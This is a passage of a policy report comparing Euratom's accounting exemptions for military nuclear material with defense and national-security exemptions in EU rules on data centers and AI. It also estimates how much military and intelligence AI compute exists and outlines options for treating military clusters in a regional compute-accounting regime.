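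The reply is that Euratom's accounts were meant to show that material stays in its declared use until the holder openly changes that use. A state that moves plutonium into defense through the proper channel does not defeat the system, because the inspectors record the departure. The system never covered how many warheads a state has.

Both positions give too little weight to the record of withdrawals from the civil accounts. If France took one tonne of civil plutonium for weapons next year, IPFM's estimate of the military stock would not reveal it, because a rise from 6 to 7 tonnes is within the margin of error. The published civil total might not reveal it either. That total rose from 96.25 tonnes at the end of 2023 to 99.5 a year later, so a withdrawal of one tonne could look like a slow year at the reprocessing plant. The Commission, however, receives monthly reports on each batch and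 would see the tonne leave. The civil accounts therefore measure additions to the weapons stock far more precisely than outsiders can measure the stock itself.

This only works if the Commission's books include the plutonium before it leaves. Most of the plutonium both countries made for weapons was produced outside safeguards, so the accounts never show it leaving. It also works less well for the public than for the inspectors, unless the state publishes its withdrawals, as Britain has done since 2000. And it fails where the state stretches the exclusion to cover civil material, as Britain did with the fuel work at Aldermaston and the reactor-grade plutonium at Sellafield. Those cases involved several tonnes of plutonium, most of which is now back in the civil accounts. The evidence supports the limited criticism that the exclusion let secrecy spread to material with no defense use, but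 it does not indicate that either government used the civil accounts to hide a supply for its weapons.

### Paragraph 14 and the submarines

States without nuclear weapons have a comparable exemption from IAEA safeguards for submarine fuel, under paragraph 14 of the agency's model agreement. This is a different rule from Article 14 of Britain's old agreement. Three governments are now working on the arrangement that paragraph 14 requires.

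Australia is the furthest along. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) recounts that on 15 September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States told the agency that they would work out how Australia could acquire nuclear-powered submarines through their partnership, AUKUS. According to its Permanent Mission in Vienna, Australia was still negotiating in June 2026, and the talks covered the structure of the material balance area and the approach to the new sites that the submarines will need.

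The balance area is hard to define because a submarine carries its fuel at sea for decades. In a hypothetical example, a reactor core starts with 200 kilograms of uranium-235 and comes ashore thirty years later with 100, and the navy states that the reactor consumed the rest. Inspectors could check that from the reactor's power logs, but the logs would also reveal how fast and how often the submarine sailed. If they had to rely on an outside estimate of consumption accurate to 10 percent, the uncertainty would be 10 kilograms, well under the 25-kilogram significant quantity. For a fleet of eight, it would be about 28 kilograms if the errors were independent and 80 if they were all in the same direction.

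Managed access could shrink these figures. Inspectors might seal the reactor before it goes to sea and measure the used fuel when it returns, without seeing the logs. But the state would have to agree to those measurements, and it will treat some details of the fuel as military secrets.

The AUKUS governments have repeatedly had to defend their plan at the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors. In the UK government's *Nuclear safeguards AUKUS statement to the IAEA Board of Governors September 2025* (2025), they complained that one member state kept putting AUKUS on the agenda and so implied a breach that did not exist. They also argued that the drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty foresaw naval propulsion and that paragraph 14 exists for it. That is a good answer to the charge that the submarines are unlawful, but it doesn't show that inspectors can keep track of the fuel, which depends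 on terms the parties haven't finished writing.

Those terms will matter to other countries. By November 2026, the IAEA Board was considering naval propulsion in Australia, Brazil and South Korea as three separate agenda items (Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna, *IAEA Board of Governors 2026*, 2026). Brazil is negotiating under a different agreement, whose other parties are Argentina, the IAEA and a joint Brazilian-Argentine agency that keeps nuclear accounts for both countries. The joint agency and the IAEA are working with Brazil on "special procedures" for its submarine fuel, according to the Australian mission's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*. The joint agency is the nearest parallel to Euratom because it is also a regional accounting body that has to decide how to treat a member's military use.

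South Korea, the last to start, announced its submarine project in May 2026 and told the IAEA that it wanted to begin consultations (The Korea Herald, *IAEA says S. Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement*, 2026). The first launch is due in the mid-2030s, and the fuel will contain less than 20 percent uranium-235 (The Korea Herald, *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans*, 2026). Anyone who diverted that fuel would have to enrich it further to make a practical weapon, so a given gap in the accounts would be less alarming than with weapon-grade fuel. The IAEA expressed satisfaction in its first report on the plan, according to 이 (2026) in *李 정부 '핵추진잠수함' 청신호?* on the Korean news site Pressian, but Seoul has not yet agreed practical verification measures with the agency.

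If a Euratom member without nuclear weapons built a nuclear-powered submarine, Article 84 would release the fuel from Euratom's accounts without a prior arrangement or a set date for its return. The state would still need an arrangement with the IAEA and would have to keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards.

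## Which European rules on computing already exempt defense and national security?

No EU law makes operators account for AI chips as Euratom makes them account for uranium. Some laws already require companies to report part of the information a regional compute regime would need, such as how much electricity large data centers use and how much computation was used to train the largest AI models. Each law treats defense differently, and a future regime would probably build on one of them.

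### Data centers above 500 kilowatts

The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 comes close to creating a register of computing sites. Its Article 12 covers data centers whose installed computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts at most, so a data center at the threshold could hold around 390 chips. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, they would need about two years to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on a model's maker. The threshold is therefore low enough to cover any civil data center that could train a leading model in a reasonable time.

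Article 12(2) exempts data centers "used for, or providing their services exclusively with the final aim of", defense and civil protection. The more plausible reading is that a center must serve only those purposes, and the EU Court of Justice has tended to read defense exemptions narrowly, as it did with Bolzano airport. But because of where "exclusively" is placed, an operator could argue that it applies only to centers that provide services to others, and that a center "used for" defense is exempt even if it does other work. A ministry could then exempt a whole commercial building by putting one military server in it.

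The exemption covers defense and civil protection but does not mention national security. As worded, it therefore does not excuse a domestic intelligence agency's data center from reporting. The agency would probably argue that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Court would then expect it to give reasons. Civil protection is exempt even though fire and disaster services have few military secrets.

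This exemption applies to individual sites based on what they are used for, regardless of who owns them. A private company's data center is exempt if it serves only the army, and an army data center loses the exemption if it also serves a civilian university.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) lists what the other centers must file in a European database by 15 May each year. An operator gives the center's name, owner, municipality and type, its installed power and floor area, and the energy the center used in the previous calendar year, with the computing equipment's share measured separately. The operator must also keep a record of its measuring points and devices for at least ten years, which would help anyone auditing the figures later.

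The regulation keeps the figures for individual centers confidential. The Commission can see all of them, a member state can see those from its own territory, and the public can see only totals for each country and for the EU. Europe therefore already has a working arrangement under which companies give a regional body sensitive data about computing sites. Euratom's accounts are similarly closed to the public.

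Even for civil sites, though, the database works poorly as a system of accounts. A training run in January 2027 would first appear in May 2028, whereas operators under Euratom safeguards report monthly. If a center's installed power changes during the year, the operator reports a weighted average. A center with 10 megawatts in the first half of the year and 30 in the second would report 20, although its installed power was never 20. So nobody could check this year's figure by adding deliveries to last year's. An operator who can't determine the installed power may instead report the maximum the building can support, provided it indicates which figure it used, so a half-empty hall could look full.

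The energy figure is more useful. Ten thousand H100s in such servers need about 13 megawatts, or roughly 112 gigawatt-hours over a year at full draw. If the operator reported 56 gigawatt-hours, an analyst who knew the type of chip could conclude that the machines had run at about half capacity, but couldn't tell whether they had trained a model or answered customers' questions.

In a colocation data center, customers install and run their own servers in rented space. The operator has to report for the whole center, and it normally measures the computing equipment's energy at the building's backup power system. An air force that rents a hall there can therefore keep its servers secret while their energy use is still counted in the total, much as naval cesium is counted in a river's total radioactivity. For figures that only the customers have, the operator may set up an anonymous internal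 reporting system, so the air force need not be named. In the first two reporting periods, an operator that could not gather enough data on its customers' computing and storage capacity had to state what percentage of the floor area its figures covered. This approach is useful for secret work because it allows a gap in the account but shows how big the gap is.

### The AI Act: systems and models

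The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI products rather than buildings. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems to the extent that they are marketed or used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" involved. The exemption depends on a system's purpose, not its owner, so a private contractor's targeting software is exempt and a defense ministry's tool for civilian tax records is not. Unlike the Energy Efficiency Directive, the act names national security in its exemption, which therefore covers intelligence agencies.

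The words "in so far" let the exemption apply to one use of a system and not to another. Recital 24 of the act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, explains how:

| Case | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Targeting software built for an army | No |
| Translation software sold to companies, then used by an army | Yes to the commercial product, no to the army's use |
| Software that finds tanks in drone images, lent to rescuers to find survivors | Yes, for the rescue work |
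| Image analysis sold from the start to both armies and police | Yes, the seller must comply |

In the last case, the armies may still use the product for defense without following the act, but the police must follow it because the exemption doesn't cover law enforcement.

The act's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, matter most for counting compute. These models can do many kinds of tasks and be built into many different systems. The act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose risks across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. These duties have applied since August 2025. They produce an account of compute use, with one entry per large model, but not of capacity, because the provider must document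 how much computation the training took but does not have to list the chips or their locations.

Article 2(3) mentions AI systems but not models, so whether a military model is exempt from notification depends on who made it and for whom.

A company that sells its model on the open market must notify the Commission, even if an army is among its customers. A defense ministry that trains a model for its own use does not have to notify, because the duties fall on providers that place a model on the EU market. The law is unclear about a company that trains a model under contract for one ministry. On a literal reading, the company has supplied a model commercially, and the exemption for systems does not cover the model. But Article 2(3) also provides that the act shall not affect the member states' powers over national security, and a government could argue that a duty to report its secret model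 would affect those powers. A court might well agree, since it would be odd for the act to exempt a finished weapon but require a filing about the model inside it.

A civil model that later goes to the military stays in the account, because its maker notified the Commission on the basis of the training, but what the military then does with the model is not counted. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and notifies the Commission. An air force then trains it further on classified data, using 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on its own cluster. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a civil company that used more than a third of the original computation to modify a model would generally count as the provider of a new one. The air force exceeds that threshold but does not report the training, because it sells nothing. The account therefore includes only 3 of the 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 71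 percent.

Computation left out of the account because it was done for defense can be added later if the model moves to civil use. A contractor that trained a model for an army and then decided to sell it to banks would be placing it on the market, and would have to notify the Commission. The entry would resemble the receipt that a civil plant records when a military plant returns plutonium, but it would be more complete in one way, because it would cover all the computation used to train the model, including the part done in secret.

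The account would still omit a lot of civil work. Providers don't need to notify the Commission of models below the threshold on this ground, and nobody has to report the computation used to run a model for its users. An intelligence agency or an advertising company could use a notified model to read millions of messages a day without adding anything to the EU's figures.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

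The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, a bill proposed on 3 June 2026, would go further toward measuring Europe's stock of compute. Its aims include tripling the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years and reducing dependence on foreign cloud companies, three of which control over 70 percent of the European market. Article 15 would require the Commission to monitor the compute capacity available in the EU, the demand for it and the gap between the two. The indicators in the bill's financial statement include installed capacity in megawatts for each member state, total general-purpose and AI compute "measured also in FLOPs", and the rate at which the EU uses its capacity. The statement does not make clear whether "FLOPs" means operations per second, which would measure capacity, or operations performed, which would measure use.

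The bill has no exemption for defense. Neither Article 1 (subject matter) nor Article 2 (definitions) contains a clause like those in the other two laws, and Article 15 does not mention military sites.

The Commission might still not count military data centers. Article 15 doesn't require data center operators to report, so the Commission would need other sources. The energy database is an obvious candidate, since the bill already uses its performance indicators for other purposes, but it leaves out exclusively military centers. The directive's exemption would then carry over into the new figures even though the bill doesn't include it. The word "available" could also lead the Commission to leave military centers out. The monitoring is meant to show whether European companies and public bodies can get enough computing power, and an official could reasonably decide that a cluster on an air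 base isn't available to them.

The planned staffing also suggests that monitoring will rely on estimates from existing data rather than inspections. The European Commission expects to need 25 full-time staff for the whole act, and most of their tasks are unrelated to monitoring capacity. By comparison, Euratom used to have six to eight inspectors working at Sellafield alone.

Defense does appear in the bill's rules on cloud services, which rent out computing over a network. The bill would rank these services in four "Union assurance levels" by how well they are protected from foreign governments. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, level 2 requires, among other things, that the staff and equipment behind the service be in the EU. Level 3 also requires the provider to be under EU ownership and control, unless the Commission has approved the foreign country concerned.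 Level 4 allows no such exception and rules out foreign control over the software.

Each member state would have a year to identify the public activities that use cloud services and matter for public order, explicitly including national security and defense, and to choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each. It would send the results to the Commission within three months, and the Commission could replace any level it found inadequate. Public bodies in these fields could then buy only services at levels 2 to 4, except in special cases, such as when no suitable service exists or the cost would be disproportionate.

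The Commission would thus gain a say in how a defense ministry rents computing, but would have no figures on the ministry's own chips. A ministry could avoid the cloud rules by running its own data center, because the rules apply to bodies that buy cloud services. In effect, computing that a ministry owns would be exempt, though no clause creates that exemption.

The bill lets member states decide how sensitive the information in a given cloud may be, but a government could still object that national security is its sole responsibility and that the Commission has no right to overrule its choice of supplier. Inside Global Tech expects the assurance levels to be one of the main points of dispute when Parliament and the Council negotiate.

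The bill also offers defense some help. Recital 20 calls on the EU to foster "highly secured computing infrastructures" for training, testing and using defense AI. Recital 19 suggests exploring "secure and verifiable compute approaches" so that people can use AI in sensitive contexts. It does not define the phrase, but technology that lets an outsider confirm what a machine did without seeing the data would be useful for managed access to a military cluster. Neither recital requires anyone to report the resulting computing capacity. Recitals explain a law and don't create duties themselves, so the effect of these two depends on the funding programs that follow.

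The bill is still some way from becoming law. Parliament and the Council have an equal say in the decision, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, a summary of the proposal. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that members of Parliament were promoting the bill in November, and the European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing updated on 18 November, still listed it as legislation in progress. Parliament's committees are working from a draft report. Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reports that a telecom industry group welcomed the draft's general direction but objected to extending the mandatory cloud requirements to private operators of critical services. Most of the act would apply one year after it takes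 effect, so even if Parliament and the Council agreed in 2027, those rules would not apply before 2028.

### Supercomputers for civil work

The AI Act exempts military work from its rules, whereas the 2021 regulation that founded the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) was meant to keep military work off its supercomputers. EuroHPC is a partnership of the EU, European states and private members that buys and operates these machines, including LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy. The regulation directs their use toward civilian applications. Research funded by Horizon Europe, the EU's main research program, must likewise focus exclusively on civil applications.

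A rule of this kind makes accounting easier. EuroHPC's managers know how many chips they have and allocate time on them project by project, so their records cover both capacity and use, and there should be no secret users to leave out. But applicants describe the purpose of their own projects, and code that simulates airflow around a fast-moving body may help design a train or a missile. Like Euratom's inspectors, the managers can only check a project against its declared use.

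The Cloud and AI Development Act could bring EuroHPC closer to defense. The Commission and the member states may entrust it with parts of the bill's program to develop AI, which should produce specialized models for defense, among other industries. The bill would also require the EU and its member states to set aside computing time for large AI projects, and EuroHPC would have to adapt its access policy. But the European Commission adds that this would not affect EuroHPC's own regulation, so the bill by itself would not lift EuroHPC's civilian focus. If European governments want armies to train models on these machines, they will have to change the regulation or decide that a model with both civil and military uses counts as civil.

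Lifting the limit on defense use of EuroHPC machines might harm their accounts more than it would add to Europe's military computing. A defense project would need secrecy, so the managers would have to either record the job without its purpose or leave it out. Recording only the number of chips and hours would keep the totals complete, but leaving the job out would create a gap in records that now balance, like the gap in the accounts of a plutonium line that handles both civil and military material.

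### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day. The treaty requires its parties to make sure that activities involving AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It doesn't require them to count chips or operations. Its drafters, unlike the EU's, dealt with defense separately from national security.

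Under Article 3(4), matters relating to national defense "do not fall within the scope of this Convention". The exemption for national security in Article 3(2) is weaker. A country "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities related to protecting its national-security interests, on the understanding that it conducts them in line with international law, including human rights law, and with respect for its democratic institutions. A government may therefore choose to apply the convention to its intelligence agency, and if it doesn't, the agency is still expected to meet those standards.

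Both exemptions depend on purpose, and both are broader than the AI Act's because neither contains the word "exclusively". A government could claim the exemption for the whole of a system that serves both border security and traffic management, because the system is "related to" national security. The AI Act would cover a system sold for both uses. The convention's wording was easier for many governments to accept, but a compute account based on it would have no clear boundary. "Matters relating to national defense" could include a chip factory, a university laboratory with an army grant, or a commercial cloud that stores a navy's payroll.

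A compute regime could use the distinction between defense and national security. Defense ministries run clusters at known bases and often publish their budgets, while intelligence agencies may conceal that a site exists. The regime could reasonably ask, for example, for a total of the ministry's compute and an assurance from the agency.

### One military hall in a commercial data center

In a hypothetical commercial data center with 20 megawatts of computing equipment, an air force rents a 5-megawatt hall, with enough power for about 3,900 H100s. Each text applies to the hall differently.

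| Text | Type of exemption | What happens to the air force's hall |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Efficiency Directive | By site, if its purpose is exclusively defense or civil protection | The center reports all 20 megawatts, with no separate entry for the hall |
| AI Act | By purpose, for AI systems | Systems used only for defense are exempt, while the center's civil customers must comply |
| Cloud and AI Development Act (proposed) | None | Nothing excludes the hall from the capacity figures, and nobody has to report it |
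| EuroHPC regulation | Reversed, with machines directed toward civil work | The air force could not expect time on a EuroHPC machine for the same job |
| Council of Europe convention | By purpose | Work in the hall is outside the convention |

Each of these texts bases its exemption on what the computers are used for, not on whether the user is an army or an agency. That use is hard for an outsider to check and easy for an operator to change. The EU's drafters limited this problem by including the word "exclusively", so a data center with even one civil customer stays in the energy database.

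A ministry can get around that test by separating its work from everyone else's. The European Commission's regulation requires a separate filing for each data center on a shared campus, so if the air force moved from its hall to its own building next door, its 5 megawatts would drop out of the figures. This needn't be bad for the accounts, because an inspector can watch a building more easily than a hall inside one. Capenhurst became easy to monitor once civil and military enrichment had separate plants. Euratom's rules for France can exempt part of a plant and keep the rest in the accounts, but no European rule on computing provides for a partly exempt data center.

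The most serious gap is that the exemption leaves no record. Euratom's operators have to record plutonium as withdrawn when it leaves for defense, but a data center that becomes exclusively military stops filing. The directive doesn't require its operator to announce the change or claim the exemption. If the air force took over all 20 megawatts next year, the center's entry would disappear from the Commission's database, and the Commission couldn't tell from that whether the center had become military or closed, or whether its operator had forgotten the deadline.

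## Where is military and intelligence computing done, and how much of it is there?

Nobody outside government knows how much computing an exemption for defense and intelligence would remove from a regional account. Governments don't publish a total, and the researchers who count AI chips worldwide have no category for military ones. Their figures can still set rough limits on how much could be missing.

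### Counting chips by owner

The broadest public count comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates chip sales from company earnings, analysts' reports and news coverage, then assigns the chips to owners. In July, Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch's figures in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) to ask how many chips an international verifier could find. They start from 20.2 million frontier AI chips, the specialized chips needed for advanced models.

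| Owner | Chips (millions) | Who is in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 | Mainly the largest cloud and AI companies |
| China | 1.12 | Chinese buyers who used official channels |
| Other | 3.36 | Smaller clouds, other firms, research laboratories and unidentified buyers |

Epoch has placed about 3 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15 percent, in identified facilities. The other 17 million aren't necessarily secret, because Epoch looked only for large data centers that it could confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images. For at least 12.7 million of the unlocated chips, analysts know the owner but not the address.

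An unknown owner is not good evidence of secrecy either. Many of the 3.36 million chips in the last row belong to ordinary businesses, such as the dozens of smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. That leaves room for hidden facilities, but an unidentified buyer may be a mid-sized company that doesn't announce its purchases.

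Military chips could be in any of the three rows. If an American intelligence agency rents 10,000 chips from Amazon, Epoch counts them under Amazon because it assigns rented chips to the cloud company. If a US weapons laboratory buys 10,000, they go under "other". A Chinese army institute's purchase goes under "China", which covers all mainland buyers, whether or not the state owns the chips. The number of chips without a known owner is therefore a poor measure of military computing, because it leaves out rented chips and includes many civil ones.

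Governments outside China own at most the 3.36 million chips in the table's last row, or 17 percent of the total, and that row also includes all the smaller companies. The table gives no upper limit on the chips they rent. In September 2026 Epoch AI also began estimating who uses the world's AI compute, but those estimates cover five AI developers and no government.

### What governments own

A separate Epoch AI list covers clusters instead of chip sales and distinguishes public from private owners. Epoch AI found that the private share of AI computing capacity on that list rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year and private ones 2.7-fold. If both grew at the same rates for another year, the private share would reach about 86 percent.

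The list covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the performance of the world's clusters, according to the technology site Tech Jacks Solutions. If every cluster missing from it were private, the public share of the world total would be only 2 to 4 percent. The military share would be lower still, because the public sector also includes universities and civil laboratories. But Epoch relies on public reports, so classified machines are among the most likely to be missing. The list is therefore better evidence of the trend than of the current share.

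The largest known public machine in May 2025 was El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. It had less than a quarter of the performance of Colossus, the largest known company cluster, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*. Weapons laboratories bought large computers long before the current AI boom to simulate warheads that their governments no longer test, and these machines can also run AI models. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to leaders of Congress that Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, had run the company's o3 model on its Venado supercomputer for national security research. He called this an exception and said the government had underinvested in comparable machines. OpenAI would gain from more government computing, but press reports also describe a shortage at the intelligence agencies.

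France's defense ministry has an AI supercomputer, Asgard, at Mont-Valérien, just outside Paris. It began operating in September 2025 under the ministry and its AI agency, according to OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025). The ministry ordered it from Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the telecom company Orange, and called it the most powerful classified supercomputer for AI in Europe. That ranking does not give the number and type of its chips, which are needed to account for its compute.

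The French weapons program also uses a machine that a register of AI chips would miss, because it runs on general-purpose processors. The Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) has run a shared defense computing center at Bruyères-le-Châtel since 2022. According to CEA's *CCMD*, the center serves the commission's defense-sector partners in a classified environment and has 768 AMD processors with a combined speed of about 2 petaflops, or 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Two H100s can match that speed, although at lower precision than scientific simulations usually need. The same register would count El Capitan's AI-capable chips, even though they spend much of their time on physics.

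The CEA will also host Alice Recoque, a European supercomputer due to open to French and other European researchers in 2027. It will thus keep the records of both a classified machine and an open one. Any regional compute regime would have to deal with the CEA as both a civil and a military operator, as Euratom did with the operators of France's and Britain's reprocessing plants.

Britain's weapons laboratory at Aldermaston also simulates warheads, but there appears to be no published count of its AI chips. There is also no public figure for the military share of the chips in France, Britain or the EU as a whole. Epoch's ownership data don't assign chips to countries, since a company based in one country may build its data centers in another.

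### What they rent

American intelligence agencies run their classified AI models mainly on Amazon's cloud. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), an article from The New York Times, describes data centers that are physically separate from those serving the public, follow stricter security rules, and have networks that never connect to the internet. Amazon has announced a $50 billion program to upgrade its government cloud services, which civil agencies also use.

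Amazon owns these chips, and Epoch's count would put them among the 15.7 million with a known company owner. The five largest cloud and internet companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. All but Meta are among the eight companies that the Pentagon has cleared to put AI on its classified networks, DefenseScoop reports. The other four are SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia and Reflection, a developer of open models. Most of the chips that an exemption for rented military computing would remove from the accounts therefore belong to companies that also have millions of civil customers.

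According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company's models run for the Pentagon in classified environments, but only in the cloud and not on devices in the field. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) OpenAI controls the safety software around its models, including programs that check whether users are breaking the agreed limits, and some of its engineers have security clearances. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a separate agreement. Unlike Euratom's inspectors, who lose access when special processing begins, OpenAI can see part of what happens after the work becomes secret, though it is a supplier with a commercial interest in the contract.

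The Pentagon also uses commercial AI models for unclassified tasks, on a platform called GenAI.mil (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Intelligence agencies without enough chips for classified work could move some problems to their unclassified networks, which run in the same commercial data centers that the public uses. Former officials warned that this might expose secrets. If agencies did this, anyone accounting for AI compute would also find intelligence work and ordinary business on the same chips.

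Some private data centers may be exempt because they stand on government land or because of claims that they serve national security. In July 2025 the US Energy Department offered four of its sites to companies that wanted to build AI data centers and power plants, as Lockwood notes in *government's role in AI*. An exemption covering all government land would include such data centers even if all their customers were civilians. According to Terrill (2026), in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*, the Justice Department told a court in June 2026 that AI data centers in Mississippi facing a pollution lawsuit were needed for national security. European courts have asked governments to justify such claims. If the claim alone were enough, a government could exempt any data center that a useful AI company depended on.

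### What the money suggests

Budgets are the best evidence of how fast the military share could grow. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for its "AI Arsenal", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. It plans to replace "scattered clusters" of chips with secure, government-owned data centers. A $4.2 billion request covers "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", a program that received nothing in 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. The White House also approved a $9 billion request for the intelligence agencies' chips.

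The table converts these sums into chips at about $50,000 each, based on the hardware cost of a planned Oracle cluster in Epoch's cluster list ($6.6 billion for 131,072 Nvidia B200 chips). It generously assumes that all the money goes to hardware and none to buildings, power or staff.

| Request | Billion dollars | Chips it could buy | Share of 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal | 29.5 | 590,000 | 2.9% |
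| Intelligence agencies | 9 | 180,000 | 0.9% |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | 4.2 | 83,000 | 0.4% |
| All three, if they don't overlap | 42.7 | 850,000 | 4.2% |

A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. If the average chip in the world's stock is about as fast as an H100, the chips bought with the three requests would equal nearly 10 percent of the stock's capacity. That would be a large share for one country's military. But Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the stock has been growing 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate the same chips would equal about 3 percent of the next year's stock.

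The Pentagon may not get the money, because both of its programs depend on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. In November, Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* that Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, thought Congress was out of time for such a bill.

Contract values are a less useful measure of military computing. According to the Brookings Institution, the Defense Department accounts for $90.7 billion, or 98.9 percent, of the potential value of federal AI contracts. But potential value is the most the government might pay, and the contracts don't separate chips from software and consulting.

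The one public clue about use comes from a Pentagon official quoted by DefenseScoop, who reported 894 million tokens a day in "agentic workflows", in which AI systems carry out multi-step tasks. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A model performs roughly two operations per token for each parameter, or internal number, that it uses. If the Pentagon's models use a trillion parameters for each token, the reported traffic would take about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations a day, which some 210 H100 chips could supply while running at a tenth of their peak speed. At that rate the Pentagon would need 15 years to reach the 10²⁵ operations at which the AI Act's extra duties begin.

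The figure probably covers only part of the military's AI use, and one official complained to Vincent in September 2026 that staff still couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil. Even so, the figure suggests that running models for soldiers used very little of the world's compute at the time. Most of the computation behind those models went into training them, which their makers did for all their customers.

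### Why chips are harder to follow than plutonium

The mix of isotopes in a plutonium sample shows how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, and so whether the plutonium suits weapons. A chip, by contrast, keeps no physical trace of whether it trained a targeting system or a translation service. The only record would be the operator's logs, which the operator can delete.

A cluster can also switch from civil to unclassified military work as quickly as it can start a new program, without the clean-out that a reprocessing plant needs between campaigns. Switching to classified work takes much longer. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that companies can't quickly convert ordinary data centers for classified government work, and that even with immediate funding, agencies would face a significant delay before new classified centers were ready. The boundary between civil and military computing is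 therefore fairly stable for classified work, which needs separate buildings, but easy to cross for unclassified military work. An exemption that covered only classified data centers would be easier to check than one that covered all military computing.

When a civil plant ships plutonium to a weapons program, it has less left, and its books record the loss. But a company can copy a trained model to a classified network and go on selling the original, so no balance of inputs and outputs would reveal the transfer. The model is a file, and one with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

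The computation behind military AI is hard to classify as civilian or military. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue that the gap between civilian and military uses is unusually small in modern AI, and note that AI weapons often rely on models from civilian research. In December 2025, France's armed forces signed a three-year agreement for models from the French company Mistral, according to Army Recognition. A civil account would include the computation that trained such models for the general market. An exemption for military clusters would remove from the account only the computation that adapts the models to military tasks and runs them.

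The Pentagon's break with Anthropic, over the limits the company wanted on surveillance and autonomous weapons, shows how little a register of chips would reveal about military and intelligence computing. Vincent reports that by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work from Anthropic's models to other companies' models. The switch may have changed military capability a good deal, but a count of chips would have recorded only whatever new hardware it required.

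Chips are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium, because errors matter for less time. Britain still can't explain a discrepancy in its weapons plutonium that goes back to the 1950s, and the plutonium will last for thousands of years. Nvidia usually releases a faster AI chip every year. By May 2026, agencies on classified networks couldn't run the newest versions of ChatGPT because they lacked the latest hardware. A thousand chips missing from a register in 2026 would still work in 2032, but would probably be a tiny part of the total by then.

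Distance matters more for a regional system. An army can use a chip on another continent, whereas a country must physically possess plutonium to make a weapon from it. A European register would omit chips that a European army rented in Virginia, with or without an exemption, and would list chips that an American agency rented in Frankfurt under the cloud company's name.

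## How could a regional compute regime treat military and intelligence clusters?

A European regime for counting AI chips would need a rule for the air force's hall in the earlier example, a 5-megawatt hall with about 3,900 H100s inside a 20-megawatt commercial data center. The regime could exclude the hall, inspect it like any other, or adopt one of three arrangements in between.

| Treatment | What the regional body receives | What it could establish | What the military gives away |
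|---|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion | A record that chips left the civil accounts | That civil chips did not simply vanish | How much capacity moved, and when |
| Declared total | A figure for all military chips | Whether the figure fits sales records | The size of the stock |
| Mixed-site rules | Full accounts for the civil part of a shared site | That the civil part balances | The amount of military work there, by subtraction |
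| Managed access | Yes-or-no answers to agreed questions | That a hall stays within an agreed limit | Very little, if the questions are fixed in advance |
| No exemption | The same records as from a civil operator | The same as for a civil operator | Possibly models, data and the pace of work |

### Full exclusion

If the regime followed Euratom's pattern, the government would assign the hall to defense and the data center's operator would record a withdrawal of 3,900 H100s. After that, the regional body would neither count the chips nor ask what they do. If the air force later gave up the hall, the operator would record the chips as a receipt. The EU's existing exemptions for military computing require no such entries, so adding them would be an easy improvement.

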